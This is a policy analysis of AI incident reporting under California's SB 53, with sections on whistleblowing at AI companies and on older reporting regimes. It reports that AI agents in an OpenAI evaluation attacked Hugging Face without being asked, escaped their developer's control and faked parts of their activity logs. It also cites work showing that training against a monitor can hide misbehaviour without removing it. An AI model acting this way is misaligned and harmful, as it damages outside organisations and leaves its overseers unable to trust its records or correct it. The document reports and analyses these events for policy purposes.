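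OpenAI has said that its review of "petabytes of agent activity logs" will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of outside organisations. More 2026 incidents will probably emerge as this work continues, so a rise in disclosures late in the year would partly reflect more searching. Anyone plotting a trend should use the date each incident happened, not the date a company announced it.

*Deviant Machines* notes, citing experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), that when developers penalise the misbehaviour an automated monitor detects, training can reduce the number of flags without removing the behaviour.

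### What California counts as a critical safety incident

A noticed event must still fit the definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, gives the final wording. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (July 2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, gives an earlier version.

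| Kind of incident | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering with or theft of model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or removal | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Realised catastrophic risk | Any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises | The same, with a revised definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
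| Deception of the developer | If the model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | The same, but only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who has them can run the model. Under the enacted California law, a developer whose model weights are stolen has no duty to tell the state unless somebody is hurt or another reporting category applies. The EU's code of practice gives its signatories five days to report such a theft.

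"Catastrophic risk" also has a technical meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
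- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The July bill had set the human threshold at more than 100 people, so the change to 50 widened the law. But the July bill had also allowed the harm to arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law requires a single incident. Ten separate attacks that each caused $200 million in damage as part of one scheme would have exceeded the financial threshold under the July wording, but would not under the enacted law.

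The enacted definition also excludes risks from information that is already public, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (September 2025) lists the limits on incident categories, which narrowed the definition, among several changes made to address opposition concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the latest amendments. Anthropic supported the bill.

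Before enacting the law, legislators also dropped a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030. The audits, proposed in the July committee amendments, would have helped uncover incidents. The state therefore depends largely on developers both to find incidents and to decide whether they are reportable.

Reports from employees provide a partial check on that decision. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report that their company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. If Cal OES listed no incidents for a year in which the Attorney General counted several employee reports, the employees might have seen dangers that fell short of the incident definition,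 or their employers might have failed to report incidents. The two totals alone would not show which explanation was correct.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, gave the state's view that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant the law to cover every security breach connected with an AI developer.

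Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare a breach with each of the law's categories. The three that require actual harm don't fit, because the breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss. The remaining category, deception, has several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena find it debatable whether the breach meets each one.

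One condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When the two wrote in July, the public record did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since reported that agents faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the condition easier to satisfy, though lawyers could still dispute whether the faked logs subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring.

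The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so KQED described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the statute. They think the condition is arguably met for a similar reason, since the test was not meant to produce an attack on an outside company.

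The greatest obstacle is the requirement that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach involved two of the model behaviours in the definition of that risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But the definition also requires a scale of harm far beyond anything that happened to Hugging Face. An unprompted attack by hundreds of coordinating agents arguably makes a billion-dollar attack more likely, but Arnold and Llerena consider the connection too remote to rely on, because almost any improvement in capability increases what could go wrong. Cal OES evidently reached the same overall answer, although its public statements don't show which condition it thought was missing.

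The breach would have had a much better chance of qualifying under the July 2025 wording. Damage to "rights in money or property" would have been enough for a loss of control to count, and Hugging Face presumably spent money on its response. A developer could still have argued that response costs are not damage to property rights. But the deception category had no catastrophic-risk condition, so faked logs might have been enough. Amendments from the summer of 2025 may therefore determine whether California's first official total includes the best-known AI incident of the year. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

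The Hugging Face case is not unusual. *Deviant Machines*, by the criminologists Frederic Lemieux and Shadi Abouzeid, codes 18 incidents of unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents and concludes that nearly all appear to fall outside SB 53's definition. It adds that a firm answer for any one incident would need a separate legal analysis. The sample includes only incidents that had become public and excludes deliberate misuse of AI by people, so it can't show how many qualifying incidents of other kinds occurred. But it suggests that the definition excludes most known incidents involving autonomous agents before anyone decides whether to report them.

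If Cal OES's first summary shows zero reports, legislators won't be able to tell from it whether developers complied. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

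New York and Illinois will soon add their own counts, but Arnold and Llerena point out that both states define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The same developers will therefore be applying the same definition to the same events. If all three states report zero incidents for 2027, that would be little more informative than a report of zero from one state.

### The case for a narrow definition

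One of several reasonable arguments for a high threshold is that it limits the number of reports to review. Cal OES must review every incident report developers submit. Suppose a developer does 5,000 evaluation runs a year and has to report each one that contains an unsanctioned action. At the UK institute's rate, it would send about 410 reports, most of them about actions that did no harm. Staff might take weeks to reach the one that needed an immediate response. Real rates could be far lower with normal safeguards in place, but the number of runs could be far higher.

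Companies also want to know in advance what they must report, because they can face a civil penalty for failing to report. A death is relatively easy to establish, but SB 53 never defines "loss of control". Engineers could disagree about whether an agent that used an unexpected website had escaped control or just interpreted its instructions loosely.

A rule can be clear without requiring an injury, though the objection to vague triggers is fair. For example, a law could cover every case in which a model gains access to an outside organisation's systems without permission. Such a law would include the Hugging Face breach and require no judgement about future catastrophes. The deception category in the enacted law is narrow and vague, so developers get little certainty even with the higher threshold.

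Confidentiality also matters because an early report may describe an unfixed security flaw or reveal how a company trains an unreleased model. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests, which reduces the risk of exposure but does not eliminate it. Arnold and Llerena accept that a wider reporting duty would need clear rules on who may see the information.

A broad reporting duty could even discourage developers from searching their logs, if finding a problem creates paperwork and attracts regulators. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar incentive for companies to do fewer or weaker risk assessments when they must report only what the assessments reveal and no rule sets a minimum standard. They suggest setting minimum standards and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. A threshold based on actual harm weakens the incentive not to look, because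 severe harm tends to become known anyway.

That last point also counts against the narrow definition. If companies report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will mostly learn about events it has already heard of. Because such events are so public, they are likely to be reported, so receiving no reports would be fairly good evidence that none had happened. But it would give no information about the escapes and near misses that might precede them.

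According to the committee's July 2025 analysis, critics of AI safety rules argued that there was too little evidence to justify regulation and that premature rules could hold back innovation. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly asked for rules informed by an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The lack of evidence is a stronger argument against restricting what companies may build than against requiring them to report incidents, because incident reports are one way to collect that evidence. Arnold and Llerena make a related criticism of the current definition. The law requires a first report only if the incident indicates greater catastrophic risk, but a developer often can't know whether it does until someone has investigated.

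Arnold and Llerena propose requiring light reports for a broad group of events, as existing state laws do, and more demanding disclosures only for a narrower group. For less urgent events, companies could report periodically instead of within days. This answers much of the concern about cost, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about volume, since someone at the agency would still have to read the light reports. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that governments will need more staff and expertise.

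### How OpenAI and California responded

In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. The company's call for a stronger law makes it harder to claim that large developers couldn't bear a wider reporting duty. Smaller companies may have fewer lawyers and engineers to spare, so OpenAI's position doesn't show whether they could.

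California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the breach. In such an investigation, he can subpoena records whether or not the incident qualifies under SB 53, so the state may eventually learn a good deal about the breach without adding to its incident count. Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for key records, but Mission Local reported in September that they had received little.

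On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that Newsom asked how the state could expand mandatory reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hacks. He also asked for recommendations on placing outside safety evaluators at AI companies.

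The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. As the Governor of California summarises it, developers would have to report more kinds of incident and undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. A wider definition of reportable incidents alone would still leave the developer to notice each event, and OpenAI's late-May warning shows how that can fail. Independent testers could notice some events themselves, but only in the tests and records they could access.

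None of this will affect the first annual summary, which covers reports made under the original definition. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's annual review by the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies and models fall under the act. It doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so the Legislature will have to revisit that definition without the review prompting it to. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency limited power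 to revise the reporting categories as the technology changes.

If legislators widen the definition, the number of reports could jump in the first year even if AI systems become safer. Cal OES could reduce confusion by publishing two totals for a while, one under the old definition and one under the new.

### What thresholds did to counts in older regimes

In Britain, a reporting threshold has already kept cyber incidents out of an official count. The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as water and electricity, to report incidents that have a significant impact on the continuity of the service. If hackers break into a water company's computers but the water supply continues, the company may not have to report it.

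The Record, a cybersecurity news site, used a freedom of information request in 2025 to obtain figures from the Drinking Water Inspectorate for England and Wales. The inspectorate had received 15 reports from water suppliers between 1 January 2024 and 20 October 2025. Ten were about operational problems with no cyber element. The other five described cyber incidents affecting systems outside the scope of the regulations, so the suppliers had reported them voluntarily. Mandatory reporting alone would therefore have shown no cyber incidents in almost 22 months. The true number could be well above five, since suppliers did not have to report incidents outside that scope.

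In November 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would extend reporting to incidents capable of having a significant impact, even if they haven't had one. California's proposed move from actual harm to loss of control is similar.

The US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles shows how report counts depend on both whether anyone notices a crash and whether it counts as reportable. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The first data release, which covered July 2021 to 15 May 2022, contained 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them Teslas.

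Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, but it was also unusually able to detect crashes because its cars send data to the company automatically. Some other manufacturers relied more on customers' complaints and might never learn that driver assistance had been on. NHTSA warned that differences in access to crash data affected the figures, and that it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the distance they travelled. Ranking manufacturers by their totals would therefore have penalised the company best able to detect its crashes.

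NHTSA changed its reporting threshold in an amended order that took effect on 16 June 2025. Previously, a crash with driver assistance active was reportable if a vehicle had to be towed, among other triggers, but a tow alone is no longer enough. For automated driving systems, manufacturers and operators had previously reported even minor property damage, and the amendment introduced a $1,000 property-damage threshold for crashes with no more serious trigger.

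Both changes reduce the number of reported crashes without preventing any. Comparing all reports from before and after June 2025 would therefore exaggerate any improvement in safety or hide a deterioration. Crashes involving a death or an airbag deployment were reportable under both versions of the order, so comparing those is fairer, provided the analyst also accounts for the increase in vehicles on the road.

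## Whether the people who know are willing to report

A person who has seen a reportable event and recognised it as one still has to decide whether to report it. One way to model this is to compare the good that the person expects a report to do with what they expect it to cost them. Someone who knows about the channel reports if

chance that the report changes something × value of that change > chance that the company identifies the reporter × chance that it then punishes them × loss from the punishment + other costs

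The value of the change is how much the person would give up to bring it about. The other burdens of reporting include the time it takes, stress and the feeling of letting colleagues down.

In an example with invented numbers, an engineer would lose $1 million in equity if the company fired them. The engineer estimates a 50% chance that the company will work out who reported and a 10% chance that it will then fire them, so the expected loss is $50,000. Other costs bring the total to $55,000. If a report has a 25% chance of getting a problem fixed, the engineer will report only problems that they would pay more than $220,000 to see fixed. If that chance drops to 5%, the threshold rises to $1.1 million. With the chance of a fix still at 25%, an anonymous form that cut the chance of identification from 50% to 10% would lower the threshold from $220,000 to $60,000.

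Hardly anyone makes this calculation before reporting, and people under stress may judge the odds badly. But the formula shows that fear and futility (the belief that reporting will change nothing) each deter people more when the other is present. A small risk of dismissal is enough to silence someone who expects the company to ignore the report.

### Knowing that the channel exists

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). One was "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and found it uncomfortable to ask, which is understandable because asking how to report a concern suggests that you have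 one.

A public whistleblower policy lets people read the rules without asking anyone. Few AI companies had published one by mid-2025, but the situation has since improved somewhat. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps.

Government channels also need time to become known. Beri and Baker (2026) note in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the whistleblower programmes of two US financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of the programmes. An AI channel could receive few reports in its first year for the same reason.

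### How many people stay silent in ordinary workplaces

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organisation that studies workplace ethics, has surveyed employees about misconduct since 1994. Its latest US figures (ECI, 2025) come from more than 2,800 employees of for-profit companies in 2023. Of these, 46% had observed misconduct, and 64% of the observers had reported it. Among those who reported, 49% believed they had suffered retaliation, which can range from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal or a lawsuit.

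Out of 100 such employees, then, 46 saw something, 29 reported it, 14 of those 29 felt punished for it, and 17 stayed silent. In EY's *Global Integrity Report* (2024), a similar share of employees, 19%, said they had chosen not to report a concern in the previous two years. The two surveys cover different countries and periods, so the match is partly luck. EY also found that 43% of board members had kept a concern to themselves. Seniority evidently doesn't remove the obstacles to reporting, though directors may also see more misconduct than others do.

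ECI's 64% would be far too high an estimate of the probability that someone reports through an internal whistleblower line. The survey counts employees who told their manager as having reported, and the line's figures usually don't include those conversations. The survey also covers everyday misconduct that has little in common with a model escaping its test environment.

Surveys of US federal employees suggest that expecting a report to be ignored deters people at least as much as fear of reprisal. The Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed employees in 1992 and 2010 and published the results in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). In both years, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report also perceived threats or acts of reprisal. When asked what would influence a decision to report, respondents gave more weight to whether the agency would act than to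 any personal consequence, and more weight to saving lives than to punishment or reward. These questions were hypothetical, and fear may matter more when people face a real decision.

In a May 2026 survey of more than 1,000 Americans, a third of workers feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct, according to Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026). The law firm, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in the result because it represents employees in disputes with their employers. Workers who fear consequences may still report misconduct, so this figure doesn't measure how many stay silent out of fear.

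### Why retaliation can appear to rise when more people report

Surveys usually measure retaliation as a share of the people who reported. This leaves out anyone too frightened to report, so a company can have a low retaliation rate because its staff are afraid.

Suppose 100 employees have each seen misconduct. Sixty are in a strong position, and 10% of them would suffer retaliation if they reported. The other 40 are junior or have hostile managers, and 60% of them would suffer retaliation. At first only the 60 secure employees report, and 6 suffer retaliation, so the retaliation rate among reporters is 10%. Then the company opens a better channel and everyone reports. Now 30 people suffer retaliation and the rate is 30%, although no manager has become more vindictive. The company still can't dismiss the increase as a statistical effect, because it encouraged people to report without protecting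 them, and 24 more people were harmed.

Reporting and retaliation often rise or fall together in survey data. IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012) describes a survey in which a record 65% of people who observed misconduct reported it, while retaliation rose from 15% to 22% in two years. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) found that reporting had reached another record, 69%, and that retaliation had risen to 44%, from 22% in 2013. Between 2020 and 2023, both reporting and retaliation fell.

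Between 2017 and 2020, however, reporting fell from 75% to 71%, according to ECI's 2025 release, while retaliation must have risen from 44% to more than 49%, because the 2023 figure of 49% was a decline. (The release gives 75% for 2017 instead of the original 69%, perhaps because it covers only for-profit companies.) So a change in who reports is one plausible reason for a rise in measured retaliation, but managers may also have become more vindictive. Asking people who stayed silent what they had expected to happen would help separate these explanations.

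### Thirty people who reported anyway

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. The cases span 15 industries, and none is about AI. For each case, the researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on interviews, news coverage and academic sources, and coded what had happened and what had encouraged or discouraged the whistleblower.

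Many of the results are ranges because the sources left some cases unclear. The lower figure includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure adds all the unclear ones.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
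| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |
| Social pressure was a deterrent | 47–77% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Among the cases clear enough to code, whistleblowers feared retaliation about as often (13 of 18) as they doubted that anyone would act (12 of 17).

But all 30 people overcame the obstacles they faced and reported, so the sample can't show which obstacle stops the most people. It also favours famous cases, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. They think this largely explains the low share who sought anonymity, since a story with a named hero is more likely to become well known. This bias may also inflate the retaliation figures, because a dramatic firing attracts journalists.

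Surprisingly, concern about damaging the organisation had discouraged only 2 of the 30, and the researchers could rule it out for 25. Concern about losing standing among other people was much more common. People with strong loyalty to their employer may be missing from the sample because they never reported. In AI, loyalty to an employer and concern about standing may be hard to separate. Beri and Baker describe the industry as relatively tight-knit, so a researcher who reports a colleague may meet that colleague's friends at the next employer.

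### Surveys of AI company staff

There is much less evidence from inside AI companies. The largest number comes from a Movchan Agency survey, summarised in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. The reasons they gave included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%).

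The question behind the 82% figure covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the figure doesn't measure silence about safety incidents alone. Someone who didn't challenge an optimistic sales claim would count. A person can also stay quiet in a meeting and write to the whistleblower line afterwards. How well the figure describes staff at the leading developers depends on whom the agency asked, and "AI workers" could mean almost anyone in the industry.

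AIWI's interviews and 2025 survey reached people inside the leading companies, but AIWI has published mainly quotations from them. One insider expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes another who wanted a channel where staff could be certain that sharing information was authorised. These remarks help explain why people hesitate, but they can't show how many do, especially since people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are more likely than their colleagues to have a complaint.

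In 2026 AIWI began a larger survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns people might raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. Respondents volunteer and don't have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through what it calls verified entry points, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. AIWI plans to publish a report.

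Because the survey relies on volunteers, its results could be biased in either direction. People with grievances have more reason to answer, but the most frightened employees may avoid the survey for the same reasons they avoid the company's reporting channel. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but it also describes catching fake responses by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey, an inconsistency that a nervous employee might well notice.

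### Equity and secrecy agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement) if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and later removed the policy. It published its Raising Concerns Policy that October.

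Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

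Ending the non-disparagement terms removed a penalty for former staff who criticize the company. It helped current staff less, because people who lose their jobs normally also lose their unvested equity. Confidentiality agreements also remain, and companies have the same good reasons for them as for wanting incident reports kept secret. But employees can find it hard to tell which disclosures the company will accept. When this is unclear, cautious people may not report things the company would have been happy to hear.

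Some AI companies have made it harder for employees to tell what they may report. The Information reports that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

### Identifying a reporter in a small team

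Even an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it through the details it contains. If only four people had access to a log, a manager who reads a report about it can narrow the source to those four. The reporter can widen that group by leaving out details, but then an investigator has less information.

Frontier AI safety has many small teams. The problem is worse for more serious events, because companies restrict access to their most capable models and most sensitive evaluations.

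Employees' willingness to report may also depend on who handles the report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. An employee might reasonably fear that the lawyers would start by asking who had talked. Routing reports to someone outside the company would reduce this fear, though the facts in the report could still identify the reporter.

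### Dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

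Korbak had been a contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The other two also spoke publicly, and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), collects their accounts. Balesni had worked on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and said OpenAI objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and had reported this within minutes.

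OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of the three researchers it fired and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The three say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company. Twenty House Democrats, who called them "apparent whistleblowers", wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared and why that justified firing them.

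The public evidence doesn't establish whether this was retaliation. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. But what remaining staff believe about the dismissals affects their willingness to report as much as the truth does. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI could check by comparing the number of reports it received, and the share that were anonymous, in the months before and after the dismissals.

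*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an earlier case that is also unresolved. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of those concerns. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a firing sends a message to everyone still at the company because almost nobody could prove that it was retaliation. All three campaign for stronger protections, but their argument holds even if OpenAI's account is correct.

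According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, two people spoke up, but the whistleblower line's count may not include their warnings. Colleagues who heard about the reply would have had more reason to think speaking up was futile.

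### Staff who spoke publicly

Some AI researchers have taken their concerns to the public. In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with public warnings within days of each other (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and posted a resignation letter on X that drew more than 100 million views within days. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) covers the reaction. Coxon warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, and was due to testify to New York City Council on 5 October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

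Public resignations are evidence that staff can be seriously worried even when a channel receives few reports, but they don't establish that the channel is broken. Not every resignation represents a missing report. A belief that the whole industry is moving too fast isn't reportable through any of the channels described so far, and a compliance officer could do little with it. Some of the people who resigned may also have raised their concerns internally first.

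Not everyone who objects has to leave. By October 2026, elite researchers were openly pressing their own companies to change (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). But a prominent researcher whom competitors would like to hire risks much less than a contractor or a junior employee, so the openness of a few such researchers is a poor guide to what others feel able to do.

### Whom the law protects

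Legal protection should lower the expected cost of reporting, if people know about it and trust it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called it a key way to increase transparency. Present and proposed laws differ in whom they cover and in what those people may report:

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
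| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Public and private employees | Violations of any law or regulation | In force |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People with work-related knowledge, including contractors and suppliers, if EU law governs their contract | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies to AI Act reports since August 2026 |
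| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees; a later version adds contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Proposed |

SB 53 protects only a small group of people. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them in the late amendments that Winshell criticised. A product engineer who sees an agent escape might not qualify either, because responding to such risks isn't the engineer's job. The act protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators.

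Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that section 1102.5 already protects employees who report violations of any law to the government or within the company. An engineer outside SB 53's protected group who believed that the employer had illegally concealed a critical safety incident should therefore have some protection. Section 1102.5 does not cover dangers that break no law, and SB 53 covers them only if the risk is catastrophic, the same high bar that keeps most incidents out of the state's count. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach might have had no violation to report and no danger large enough to qualify.

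Bullock and Arnold also warned against protecting only people who report breaches of company policy. That limit would give companies a reason to keep their safety policies weak, since each promise in them would give staff another protected ground for complaint.

In Europe, protection against retaliation for AI Act reports didn't begin until August 2026, more than eight months after the AI Office opened its Whistleblower Tool. The Commission acknowledged the gap, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted, and relied on encryption and confidentiality in the meantime. AIWI, which had advised on the tool, argued that product safety law might already protect some reporters. Any reading of the tool's first annual figure should still account for the uncertain legal protection its users had for most of that year. A California employee with a US contract can use the tool but still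 can't rely on EU law if the employer finds out.

The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, this time including contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described both as proposals. If Congress does not pass the original bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

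The federal proposal protects people who reasonably believe a danger is "substantial and specific". The same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Some states already go further than SB 53. New York's protections are not limited to reports of legal violations, and Illinois protects employees who disclose substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

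### Whether rewards would help

Protection makes reporting less risky, and a reward gives people something to gain from it. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Its programme helped recover more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, possibly with higher percentages because AI staff have so much to lose.

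The best evidence that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing comes from experiments. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 literature review by Wallmeier that found this effect. Beri and Baker's own cases are less informative. Money was a motive in 27% of them, but only four of the 30 people had used a process that could have paid a reward, so the sample can't show what would have happened if rewards had been widely available.

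One objection to payment is that it might weaken moral motives, which were present in at least 87% of the cases. Wallmeier found conflicting experimental evidence on this. In a 2010 study, pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could receive a share of any money recovered said their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. These reported motives suggest that people can still act for moral reasons when they might be paid. But everyone in the study had decided to report, so it can't show how many others the money attracted or put off.

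Rewards could also attract false or useless reports. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people, mostly for tips from earlier years. Beri and Baker argue that bad tips do little damage if the regulator can reject them reliably, but that takes staff, and critics consider the SEC's team of 30 to 50 far too small. Rewards could also draw reports away from internal channels. This problem may be smaller than it sounds, since three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first raised the matter inside their organisation, but people whose tips earned nothing may have behaved differently.

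For AI, the greater difficulty is that a share of a small penalty is worth little. A 30% award from New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. Rewards would work best for clear violations with large fines, such as smuggling AI chips. They would do little for an engineer who thinks a lawful test is reckless, because a danger that breaks no law brings no penalty to share.

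### What each obstacle does to the count

Fear probably raises the share of reports that are anonymous, but the evidence here doesn't measure this. Only 4 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity, although most suffered retaliation. Their sample is biased towards famous cases, so that figure is nearly useless for a company hotline.

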